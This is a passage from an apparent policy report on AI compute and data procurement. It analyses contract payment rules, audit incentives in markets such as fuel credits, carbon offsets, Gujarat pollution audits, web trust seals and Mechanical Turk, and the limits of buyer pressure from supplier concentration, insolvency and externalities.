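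The same temptation could be much larger in a compute contract. If a developer agrees to rent 1,000 GPUs for a year at $3 per GPU-hour and the market price then falls to $2, leaving the contract would save it about $8.8 million, so it might look very hard for a fault during the acceptance test.

Priest analysed this problem in a 1978 article on non-conforming goods. Rejection sends goods back to a seller that may have little use for them and must pay to move and resell them. Damages avoid this waste, but someone has to price the defect. A buyer with a right to reject can also exploit the seller's costs. If a fault reduces the goods' value by 2 but taking them back would cost the seller 20, the buyer can threaten to reject them and demand a discount of almost 20.

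A right to cure removes much of this leverage. In the New York case *T.W. Oil v. Consolidated Edison* (1982), a utility ordered low-sulphur oil and received oil containing 0.92% sulphur. Oil prices had fallen substantially since the parties signed, and the utility rejected the shipment. Within a few days, the seller offered a replacement with no more than 0.5% sulphur. According to *Sales and Leases Outline*, the court held that the seller was entitled to a reasonable time to deliver it, even though the deadline had passed. The utility could therefore insist on the right oil but couldn't use the seller's mistake to avoid paying the agreed price.

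Replacement can also protect buyers from opportunism. Chapman and Meurer point out that a refund doesn't fully protect a buyer if the price has risen. If GPU rental prices rise from $3 to $4 an hour, a refunded customer must pay $1 an hour more for the same capacity elsewhere. A customer that has adapted its software to one supplier's cluster is especially exposed, since the supplier could refund it and then charge it more for a new contract. A duty to replace faulty machines at the original price prevents this, although a court will generally award damages instead of ordering the supplier to replace them.

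Refunds are also easy to abuse when a buyer can benefit from the goods before returning them. Chapman and Meurer give the example of someone who wears a dress to a party and returns it the next morning. A developer could do the same by training on a dataset and then rejecting it. If the supplier owed corrected data instead of a refund, the developer would have less to gain because the developer would still have to pay.

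But sellers can abuse cure rights as well. Suppose a supplier lies about poor data and sells it for 100, and can correct it for 30 if caught. With a 40% chance of detection, the cure costs 12 on average, so the supplier expects to keep 88. It would get only 60 by selling the data honestly. The right to cure therefore makes lying worthwhile even when the test would otherwise have deterred it.

The UCC partly addresses this by allowing cure after the delivery deadline only if the seller had good reason to expect the buyer to accept the original delivery. A compute or data contract could go further. It could allow only one attempt to cure, charge the supplier for the retest, and deny cure to a supplier that knew about the fault. In Cohere's contract with Boost Run, the delay to the monthly fee already acts as a penalty.

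### Choosing a payment rule

| Payment rule | Who bears the risk of poor supply | What someone must show | How someone can abuse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount for unverified supply | The buyer | Nothing | Poor suppliers collect a price based on the average |
| Holdback | The supplier, up to the amount held | A fault before the deadline | The buyer invents a fault to keep the money |
| Warranty | The supplier, up to its cap and assets | A breach and the resulting loss | The supplier contests valid claims, or the buyer is careless |
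| Right to refuse | The supplier, until acceptance | A failed test or other non-conformity | The buyer escapes a bad bargain |
| Audit credit | The buyer, unless someone guarantees the audit | That the supplier passed | The supplier picks a lenient auditor |

Any of these rules can separate good suppliers from poor ones only if posing as good costs a poor supplier at least 40. Accepting the rule must also cost a good supplier less than 8 if nobody else has accepted it, or less than 40 if every other good supplier has. A discount of 8 doesn't separate them because it costs both kinds of supplier the same amount.

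A holdback can deter poor suppliers and still attract good ones, but it may have to be very large. With a 40% chance of detection, a holdback of 10 costs a poor supplier only 4 on average, which is too little to deter it. The developer would have to hold back the whole price of 100. If a good supplier borrows the withheld money at 12% annual interest, a six-month delay costs it 6. A 1% chance that the developer wrongly keeps the money adds 1, for a total of 7, which is just low enough to attract the first good supplier. A warranty capped at 100 would deter a poor supplier equally well without the borrowing cost, but only if the supplier could pay.

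A right to refuse works well for claims that a developer can test before acceptance, such as GPU speed. For copyright clearance, a developer could instead combine an audit credit with a warranty backed by insurance or money in escrow. The credit would encourage the supplier to check its rights, and the warranty would cover some of what the auditor missed.

Payment rules also affect which claims suppliers verify. Suppose a developer pays a bonus of 10 for a report on a dataset's accuracy and nothing for one on its copyright status. If the accuracy report costs the supplier 4 and the copyright report costs 15, the supplier will buy only the accuracy report, even if copyright is the larger risk. To get both, the developer would have to pay at least 15 for the copyright report or make the supplier bear enough of the copyright risk that checking it saves the supplier money. The developer will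 do either only for risks that could cost it money, so harm to people outside the sale may never affect the price.

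## What happened in other markets where buyers bore the risk of false claims?

Regulators and companies have tried many of these payment rules in markets for fuel credits, carbon offsets, pollution audits, website seals and online piecework. These markets differ too much from AI supply to be a reliable guide to how a GPU or data supplier would behave, but they can show how suppliers, auditors and buyers respond when somebody has to pay for a false claim and when nobody does.

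### Renewable-fuel credits

Since 2006, a US programme has required oil refiners and fuel importers to support a set volume of renewable fuel each year. Producers of biodiesel or ethanol create credits, called Renewable Identification Numbers, for each batch they make. Refiners must hand in enough credits every year, and they can buy the credits without the fuel, in which case they never see the fuel and have to trust that it was made.

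The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran this market on a "buyer beware" basis. A refiner that used a false credit broke the rules even if it had bought the credit in good faith, and had to replace it with a valid one. Advanced Biofuels USA's *QAP 2.0* describes several damaging frauds that came to light in 2011 and 2012. In one well-known case, Rodney Hailey, the owner of a Maryland company, sold about $9 million of credits for biodiesel he had never made.

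EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014) reports that some refiners responded by buying only from producers they trusted, and some began auditing factories themselves. There were too many producers to audit them all, so some of the smallest had trouble selling even valid credits. According to Jones Day's *EPA Finalizes Renewable Identification Number Quality Assurance Program* (2014), buyers of false credits also sued the traders who had sold them, seeking compensation.

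A refiner can have good reason to avoid small producers even if it thinks they are as honest as large ones. For example, a $20,000 inspection adds 0.04 cents to the cost of each credit if the producer sells 50 million credits, but 4 cents if it sells 500,000.

In 2013, the EPA proposed two voluntary audit programmes. Under both, buyers who used a false credit had a defence against civil penalties if an approved auditor had verified it. The programmes differed in how closely the auditor watched the factory and in who replaced a false credit if the producer didn't.

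| | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks on the factory | Continuous monitoring | Quarterly visits and document reviews |
| Who replaces a false credit | The auditor, up to 2% of the credits it verified over five years | The refiner, except for the first 2% of its yearly obligation |

EPA hoped that option A would help small producers, because refiners would no longer fear having to replace their credits. But auditors had to keep credits or money under a third party's control, ready for immediate replacement, and they found this expensive. Four auditors informally registered to offer option A, but only one used it. By February 2014, auditors had informally verified or were checking nearly 480 million credits, less than 20% of them under option A. Many small biodiesel producers told EPA they feared they couldn't afford option A. EPA ended it after 2014 and kept a single programme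 similar to option B.

Under the final rule, a refiner has to prove six things to use the defence, including that it had no reason to know the credit was false, didn't cause the problem and had no financial interest in the producer. Even then, it must replace the credit if the producer doesn't. Oil companies objected to replacing credits that somebody else had faked, but EPA kept the duty to give refiners a reason to scrutinise the auditors. From 2014 to 2016, it exempted a small share of verified credits from replacement. A refiner that needed 100 million credits and unknowingly used 3 million false ones would have had to replace only 1 million.

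This defence is narrower than the one California first considered for certified AI models, which could have defeated an injured person's whole claim. A law on training data could copy the EPA's approach by protecting a careful buyer from fines while requiring it to compensate authors.

Fuel credits are easier to audit and replace than training data. An auditor can check whether a factory bought enough vegetable oil to make the biodiesel it claims, but no similar calculation can show who wrote a story. A refiner can replace a false credit with a valid one, but a developer can't replace a pirated book after training a model on it. EPA's rule is better evidence that small producers were harmed than that audits helped them, because EPA wrote it before the final programme began and could only predict that audits would make their credits easier to sell.

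### California's carbon offsets

A carbon offset credit represents a tonne of greenhouse gas that a project, such as a dairy or a forest, has kept out of the air or removed from it. Companies covered by California's emissions cap could initially use these credits for up to 8% of their obligations. If the California Air Resources Board (CARB) later invalidates a credit, the company that used it must replace it. The Environmental Defense Fund (2020), which supports this rule, argues that it makes companies choose offsets more carefully.

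A company can lose a credit even if the project measured its emissions correctly. In 2014, CARB invalidated 88,955 credits connected with the waste company Clean Harbors. The Environmental Defense Fund attributes this to violations of an operating permit under federal waste law. Measuring how much gas the company destroyed wouldn't have revealed the violations. A developer faces a similar risk when it buys accurate data that the supplier collected unlawfully.

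CARB's power to invalidate a credit normally lasts eight years. Under the rule text that Justia published in September 2024, this period could be cut to three years if a different firm repeated the verification.

A project benefits from a second check because the shorter period makes its credits less risky to buy. Suppose a credit costs $10 and has a 1% chance of being invalid in any year. The buyer's expected loss is about 77 cents over eight years, compared with 30 cents over three, so the second check is worth nearly 50 cents per credit. A project with 100,000 credits could spend almost $50,000 on it, but a project with 5,000 credits could justify spending less than $2,500. The rule may favour large projects for the same reason that refiners favoured large fuel producers.

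Sellers could also take the risk back by contract. The seller of a "Golden" credit promised to replace it if CARB invalidated it. Ecosystem Marketplace's *Invalidation Risk Still Shadows California Offsets Market* reports, based on a small number of responses, that Golden credits sold for 12–13% more than other credits. The Climate Trust, which develops offset projects, reported a price gap of 8–11%, or $0.80 to $1.10 per credit.

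These premiums show that buyers valued the guarantee, but not that Golden credits came from better projects. The premiums also look high. If a credit and its replacement each cost $10, a buyer that cares only about its average loss should pay $1 for the guarantee only if the chance of invalidation is at least 10%. Buyers may have thought the risk was that large, expected replacements to cost more, or wanted certainty. They could also buy insurance, which might be safer than a promise from a small seller that could go bankrupt.

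At first, forest owners rather than buyers had to replace invalid credits from forest projects. California moved that duty to buyers in July 2014. In Ecosystem Marketplace's *California To Put Buyers On*, the president of the Climate Action Reserve, which registers offset projects, predicted that more forest owners would start projects once they no longer carried this risk. One market consultant thought buyers would pay slightly more for forest credits issued before the change. But The Climate Trust quotes someone who said that most companies were already trading forest credits on the new terms. If so, the legal change had less effect than it appeared to, because companies had already moved the risk to buyers by contract.

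The Environmental Defense Fund considers buyer liability a success. It acknowledges that the rule initially worried project developers but argues that setting clear rules in advance reduced the uncertainty. Companies used offsets to meet about 4.5% of their obligations in 2013 and 2014, and a larger share later. This is good evidence that the rule didn't destroy the market, but weak evidence about the quality of the credits, since companies might buy bad credits as readily as good ones if they expect CARB to accept both.

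Badgley and colleagues (2022) estimated that about 29% of the Californian forest credits they analysed did not represent real climate benefits, largely because of how CARB's own formula calculated a forest's starting point. Buyer liability gave companies little reason to avoid those credits, because the projects had followed the formula. A developer that has to replace "uncertified" data would likewise have no reason to look beyond the certificate's definition of a valid licence.

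### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, false claims mainly harmed people living near polluting factories. The case is still useful because researchers ran an experiment on who should choose and pay an auditor.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the regulator. Auditors need a certificate, which they can lose for false reports, and can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800), so many auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements they reported.

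Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central fund.
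3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors in the ordinary system were unreliable. For airborne particles, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Auditors also reported readings at 75–100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while the engineers found readings in that range at only 19%. Readings in that range made plants look legal without making them look suspiciously clean.

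Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

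About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties help to explain this. Plants slightly over the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities in less than 10% of cases, but plants more than ten times over the limit did in more than 70%. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. If a developer keeps paying full price after a bad audit, its suppliers have little reason to improve.

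The emissions result is less certain than the reporting result. It depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an auditor could have kept the money and still invented the readings.

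The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

A buyer of short stories could copy the repeat visits by paying a second auditor to contact a random fifth of the writers again. Repeat checks would be harder to use for safety audits, since two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about a model. Someone would also have to organise the random assignment of auditors. Gujarat's regulator could tell plants which auditor to use, but a single customer usually can't impose one on a cloud company with hundreds of other customers. An insurer or a group of large buyers might be able to.

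### Website trust seals

In the 2000s, many websites paid up to $7,999 a year to display a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company. TRUSTe relied heavily on websites' descriptions of their own practices, and it told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified websites among about half a million of the most popular ones. He judged their trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software registered with websites and downloaded their programs to check for problems such as junk mail and spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

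| Seal | Certified sites rated untrustworthy | Other sites rated untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a user's trust only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it. In the data Edelman analyzed, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A user who saw the seal and knew nothing else should have trusted the site slightly less. The pattern remained after Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and whether they were commercial.

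Adverse selection could explain this result. A site with a bad reputation or intrusive practices has more to gain from looking safe, and it will buy a seal if the certifier is unlikely to turn it away. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without finding that any of them required a member to change its practices. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by the later SiteAdvisor ratings, compared with 3.4% of those certified in January 2006. This comparison depends on the assumption that the older sites hadn't changed since TRUSTe certified them.

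BBBOnLine, a competing programme, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles complaints. Its results look better, but 287 sites are too few to be sure. Three of them were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the usual rate of 2.5%, and that difference could be luck. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, BBBOnLine's members came out somewhat worse than others, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. The programme had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications when Edelman studied it, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

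TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also pointed out that two of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name no longer held certificates. Edelman (2006) agreed that the two sites no longer held certificates, but both had held them in January 2006.

A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were measuring different things. One of the criticised sites, Maxmoolah, generated 485 emails a week to a test address, but its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it could have met TRUSTe's standard despite the volume of email. Edelman replies that users treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct. AI customers could make the same mistake with an ISO 42001 certificate, although a company spending $20 million has much more reason to check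 the certificate's scope than someone signing up for a free gift.

### Unpaid work on Mechanical Turk

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, companies and researchers ("requesters") pay people online for small tasks such as labeling images, answering surveys or transcribing text. Many developers have used it to create training data. Its payment rule protects buyers far more than a warranty does. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2018) explains that a requester could refuse to pay for finished work for any reason and still keep the work. Workers had no right of appeal, and Amazon did not settle disputes.

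This rule lets requesters reject careless work easily, but it also lets them keep good work without paying for it. *Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers on the marketplace's terms, and 437 of those comments concerned rejected work. The workers accepted that some rejections were fair, but they described others that resulted from the requester's own mistakes. One worker lost payment for entering an "old code" that the survey had supplied, and another for skipping a translation that wasn't in the task.

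The comments can't show how often requesters wrongly refused to pay, because the researchers had asked about the rules on rejection, and workers with complaints may have been keener to answer. Turkopticon, a group that represents workers, gives further examples in its *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, including a requester who cancelled a study at the last minute and others who gave reasons as vague as "Wrong Answer". Turkopticon also reports that one requester rejected all the work that a group of people had done for it. Only some of them later had their rejections reversed.

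When a requester rejected a submission, the worker lost the payment and their approval rate fell. Requesters used that rate to decide who could take better-paid tasks. Workers responded by avoiding unfamiliar requesters, choosing tasks with clear instructions and sharing ratings of requesters on Turkopticon's website.

Benson and colleagues measured the effect of those ratings in three studies. In the first, they created 36 requester accounts and gave them good ratings, bad ratings or none. Accounts with good ratings attracted workers about 50% faster than unrated accounts and twice as fast as those with very bad ratings. They estimated that if a well-rated requester paid $1 for a task, an unrated one would have to pay about $2 to attract workers equally quickly, and a badly rated one almost $3.

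The researchers then had an assistant do tasks without knowing the requesters' ratings. The advertised payments were similar, but well-rated requesters paid 40% more per hour of work, because their tasks took less time and they were more likely to pay. Finally, the researchers looked at periods when the ratings website crashed. Among well-rated requesters, small ones lost workers and larger ones gained them. Badly rated requesters were largely unaffected, presumably because the people working for them didn't check the ratings.

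An unrestricted right to refuse therefore has a disadvantage for the buyer. Workers can't easily distinguish an honest new requester from a dishonest one, so the honest one has to pay more or wait longer. A new AI laboratory that demanded a similar right from data vendors might face the same problem. Established vendors are better protected than individual workers because they can negotiate terms and sue over a large unpaid bill. But a small vendor that hands over a dataset before the buyer approves it is in much the same position as a worker, since the buyer can refuse the dataset and still keep a copy.

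McInnis and colleagues propose several ways to make rejection safer, including warning both sides when a task appears broken, letting workers repair rejected work, and resolving disputes collectively. The repair option resembles the seller's right to cure in the UCC.

### How the five markets compare

| Market | Was the claim checkable? | Who chose the checker? | Who bore the loss? | Did honest small suppliers suffer? |
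| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel credits | Yes, with access to the factory | Market participants, from auditors EPA had approved | The refiner, if the producer didn't replace the credit | Yes, after the frauds |
| Carbon offsets | In part | Usually the project | The company that used the credit, unless the seller guaranteed it | Possibly, through the cost of a second check |
| Gujarat audits | Yes, by repeating the measurement | The plant, or the researchers at random | People exposed to the pollution | Unknown, but careful auditors faced cheaper rivals |
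| Trust seals | In part, with automated tests | The website | Its users | Unknown |
| Mechanical Turk | Often, but nobody independent checked | The requester judged the work itself | The worker, if the requester wrongly refused to pay | Yes |

Claims may go unchecked even when they can be checked. In Gujarat's ordinary system, most plants that exceeded the limit for particles had reports showing that they met it, although measuring chimney smoke is routine. The plants chose the auditors, and nobody who relied on the reports paid for better ones. EPA left the choice of auditor to the market but made refiners replace false credits, so refiners had a reason to avoid lenient auditors. Users of websites certified by TRUSTe had no such protection, because the websites chose the certifier and TRUSTe owed users nothing when a seal was misleading.

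Small suppliers suffered for different reasons in the fuel market and on Mechanical Turk. Workers needed independent review of rejections, whereas honest fuel producers needed a cheaper way to prove their honesty to many buyers. If 20 refiners each spend $20,000 to inspect the same producer, they spend $400,000 in total to learn roughly the same thing. One audit that all 20 accepted would cost $20,000. A small data vendor that sells to several AI laboratories would benefit in the same way if the laboratories agreed to accept one audit of its licences.

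## Where does pressure from buyers fail?

A clear contract and a reliable test protect a developer only if it is able and willing to enforce its rights. The developer may have nowhere else to buy, or it may supply itself. The supplier may have no money to pay a claim. Both companies may prefer not to know about a fault, and if it harms only outsiders, they may have little reason to fix it.

### When there is no other supplier

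A threat to leave works only if the developer can find another supplier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data doesn't cover every owner.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* measures concentration by adding the squares of each company's share of publicly reported relationships between companies. By this measure, compute and hardware are as concentrated as if about 18 companies had equal shares, although the network contains 740. Data is as concentrated as if about 38 companies had equal shares, out of 559. A developer therefore probably has more choice when it buys data. But the study counts relationships rather than revenue, so a $10 billion contract can count the same as a small one.

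Scarcity makes leaving a supplier even harder. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for Nvidia's H200 GPUs rose 160% during 2026. The figure comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Suppose a developer has a year left on a contract for 1,000 H200s at $2 an hour each, and the market price has risen to $5.20. If the machines run 20% slower than promised, the lost capacity is worth about $9 million at the new price. The supplier knows that the developer will probably keep the slow machines, because replacing the whole cluster would cost $28 million more than the old contract.

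A legal update on Mondaq adds that switching can take a lot of engineering work, and that some compute contracts restrict use by the supplier's competitors. Developers do sometimes rent from competitors. The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans* reports that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, earned $7.6 billion from its AI unit in one quarter, mostly by renting capacity to Anthropic, Google and others. A customer in that position might tolerate a fault to avoid losing its capacity to a competitor.

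Nvidia may also influence who gets capacity. Under a programme announced in July 2026, it makes a take-or-pay commitment to part of a new data centre, which helps the owner borrow. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the rental revenue above an agreed minimum. BusinessToday (2026) reports a 50% share in the proposed deals. Nvidia had committed $36 billion by 26 July.

In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had put some deals on hold and told some cloud companies in the programme to lease its GPUs only to customers Nvidia approved. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, a spokesperson replied that the programme was "still in place" and continued to evolve, but didn't address the reported approval rule. If the report is right, a developer that Nvidia rejects can't lease the GPUs from those companies by offering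 to pay more.

Chinese developers have even fewer alternatives. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia hasn't confirmed or denied this. One source described a proposal for the Chinese developer Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. A customer that prepays more has less left to withhold if something goes wrong.

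Smaller developers could respond by buying together. If ten developers each use 3% of a supplier's capacity, together they can threaten to remove 30% of its business unless it accepts an independent acceptance test. If the group buys $1 billion of compute a year and spends $2 million a year on running itself, its members' compute costs rise by 0.2%. They would also need legal advice, because competitors that share plans or agree on prices can break competition law.

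Pooled procurement doesn't create more capacity, so a supplier with a waiting list can refuse the group's terms and sell to someone else. More chips might not help either, since Amazon reportedly has billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses, partly because it lacks the power to run them.

### When a developer supplies itself

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and trains its Gemini models on them. According to Epoch AI, these chips gave Google more AI compute than any other company had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta presumably use mostly their parent companies' machines, although Meta also rents some.

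If Google's own data centre is slow, its AI researchers can complain, but they can't sue Google or reject the machines. A refund from one division to another wouldn't make the company richer or poorer. Google still has a good reason to fix slow machines, because it bears the whole loss. But it has no outside compute customer asking for proof that its training clusters are secure. The same problem arises when a developer trains on its own users' posts or on text written by its earlier models.

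Rules that apply only to sales could make self-supply more common. If a law required a $100,000 certificate for every dataset a developer bought, but not for data it collected itself, some developers would collect more of their own.

A public standard could set the same security requirements for owned and rented clusters, and customers could refuse to buy access to a model unless its developer met them. Writing the standard might cost about $3 million, if 20 experts earning $300,000 a year spent a quarter of their time on it for two years. Developers would then have to pay for the controls and record-keeping. But a voluntary standard has little effect if customers don't ask for it or nobody checks compliance, and large developers might influence the requirements to suit their existing systems.

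### When the supplier can't pay

A court can award a developer $100 million in damages that the supplier can't pay. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had $87.4 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of shareholders' equity on 30 September. If its assets were worth 5% less than their book value, it would owe more than it owned.

Westbrook and Shankar report in *Le retour de Jensen Huang n'apporte guère de répit* that in late November, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a 68% chance of default within five years. This probably overstates the risk, because sellers of that insurance charge extra for taking it on. Traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%.

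CoreWeave's management says its $104 billion backlog of contracted revenue can cover its debt commitments, though EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) notes that part of that revenue depends on CoreWeave delivering the service. "Neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI compute, need to spend tens of billions of dollars, mostly borrowed, before they can earn the revenue in their backlogs, according to an analyst quoted in IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026).

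Customers with damages claims usually rank behind lenders that have security over the GPUs. Suppose a bankrupt supplier's assets sell for $600 million, and it owes $500 million to secured lenders and $400 million to everyone else. The other creditors share the remaining $100 million, so a developer with a $20 million judgment gets $5 million, even if its contract had no liability cap.

The developer may also lose its cluster if its supplier goes bankrupt, because US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company abandon many of its contracts. Advisers interviewed in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expect a neocloud's machines to keep running under a new owner, though perhaps at a different price. One warns that replacement capacity is hard to find and suggests running the most important work with two suppliers, which can be very expensive. A developer that depends on a financially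 weak supplier may therefore pay a disputed bill, even if it has the right to withhold payment, rather than risk pushing the supplier into bankruptcy.

Nvidia has supported some of these suppliers. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's excess compute until April 2032. But Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's Vision for the New Nvidia* reports that Nvidia's finance chief told some investors the company wouldn't offer financial support to every neocloud.

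A law could instead require suppliers to carry insurance. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear reactor operators to buy insurance and, if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, to contribute to a shared fund. For a data supplier with a 1% annual chance of a $30 million claim, the average loss is $300,000 a year. If the insurer adds 50% for its expenses and profit, the premium is $450,000, which is 15% of revenue for a supplier with $3 million in annual revenue.

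Insurance would still leave some victims unpaid. Policies have limits and usually exclude deliberate fraud. A defect in a popular GPU or dataset could also produce hundreds of claims at once, too many for one insurer to pay. And if insurers refuse to cover a supplier because they can't estimate its risk, compulsory insurance effectively bans that supplier from the market.

### When neither side wants to know

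A free test can't hurt a developer that may ignore the result. It can hurt one that has to act on what it finds.

Suppose a dataset has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault. If a test finds the fault, the developer has to delay its launch at a cost of $30 million, and the supplier has to refund it $2 million. If nobody tests, the fault will cost the developer $8 million in later claims and the supplier nothing. On average, even a free test leaves the developer $2 million worse off and the supplier $200,000 worse off, so both would rather skip it. If the fault would also cause users $50 million of uncompensated harm, testing would save the developer, supplier and users a combined average of $2.8 million.

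Copyright law can also discourage developers from checking their training data. US courts can award up to $30,000 per work for ordinary infringement, but up to $150,000 if it was wilful. If a developer finds 200 pirated books in its training data and keeps using them, its maximum exposure on those books could rise from $6 million to $30 million. It could stop using them, but that may require expensive retraining if a model has already learned from them.

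In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated a company's "wilful blindness" as knowledge. The company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents without telling him about the copying. A developer that told its auditor to skip a suspicious folder might face the same argument. But the rule applies only if the company believes there is probably a problem and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that simply never orders an audit is much harder to hold liable under this rule.

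Independent reporting lets employees disclose problems that their companies would rather keep quiet. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A similar office for AI could take reports from a supplier's engineers or data workers without the consent of the supplier or the developer. California already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents, but the requirement doesn't cover a company that only sells data or rents out GPUs.

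A reporting office with 20 investigators might cost $4 million a year, and companies would have to spend time answering mistaken reports. Waiving penalties also weakens the incentive to avoid violations. More importantly, employees can report only what they know. If nobody ran a test, there may be nothing to report, so some tests would have to be compulsory.

### When the benefit goes to other people

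Suppose an independent check that a scientific dataset contains no instructions for making dangerous pathogens costs $5 million. The check is worth $2 million to the developer, because it protects its reputation, and $20 million to everyone else, because it makes an attack less likely. The total benefit is $22 million, so the check is worth doing. But the developer won't pay $5 million for something worth $2 million to it, so the supplier can't recover the cost by charging more.

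Economists call the $20 million an externality, an effect on people outside the transaction. It's the most serious limit on buyer pressure because it remains even if the developer has ten honest, solvent suppliers and a perfect contract. The people who would benefit could in theory pay for the check themselves, but if the $20 million is spread evenly across 2 million people, each gains only $10 and has little reason to organise the others.

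Pooled procurement might help if several developers buy the same dataset. Ten developers that each value the check at $2 million could split its $5 million cost, though each would be tempted to let the other nine pay. If the check is worth only $400,000 to each of them, they won't buy it even together, because their combined benefit is $4 million and they still don't count the benefit to outsiders.

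The developer would pay for the check if it had to bear more than $3 million, or 15%, of the outside harm. Liability to victims could achieve this, but they may be unable to trace an attack to a dataset. Compulsory insurance has the same weakness, because an insurer won't offer a discount for preventing harm it doesn't expect to pay for. A public subsidy of slightly more than $3 million would also work, but some of the money might go to developers that would have paid for the check anyway.

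Direct regulation could require the check. The main difficulty is deciding when the check is worth its cost. Suppose developers make 100 purchases. In 20 of them, the check is worth $20 million to outsiders, as above. In the other 80, the data is almost harmless, so the check is worth only $1 million to outsiders.

| Rule | Cost of checks | Total benefit | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No requirement | $0 | $0 | $0 |
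| Check every purchase | $500 million | $680 million | $180 million |
| Check only the 20 risky purchases | $100 million | $440 million | $340 million |

The rule that targets risky purchases works best, but the regulator needs staff who can identify them, and suppliers have a reason to describe their data as harmless. Checking every purchase is simpler and still better than no rule in this example, but it would do more harm than good if fewer than about one in ten purchases were risky.

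The regulator doesn't need a precise estimate of the outside benefit, because the check is worth requiring whenever that benefit exceeds $3 million. It would still be worth requiring if the true figure were $4 million instead of $20 million. But regulation can't prevent a harm that no available test detects, and a national regulator may have no power over a foreign developer whose model people can download anywhere.

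### Do strict rules favour large suppliers?

Opponents of strict rules argue that large suppliers can afford them and small ones can't, so the rules leave buyers with even fewer alternatives. Some evidence for this comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which made websites more responsible for how their technology vendors handled personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors a week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to keep large vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of that year, so the study is better evidence of a shock to small vendors than of permanent damage.

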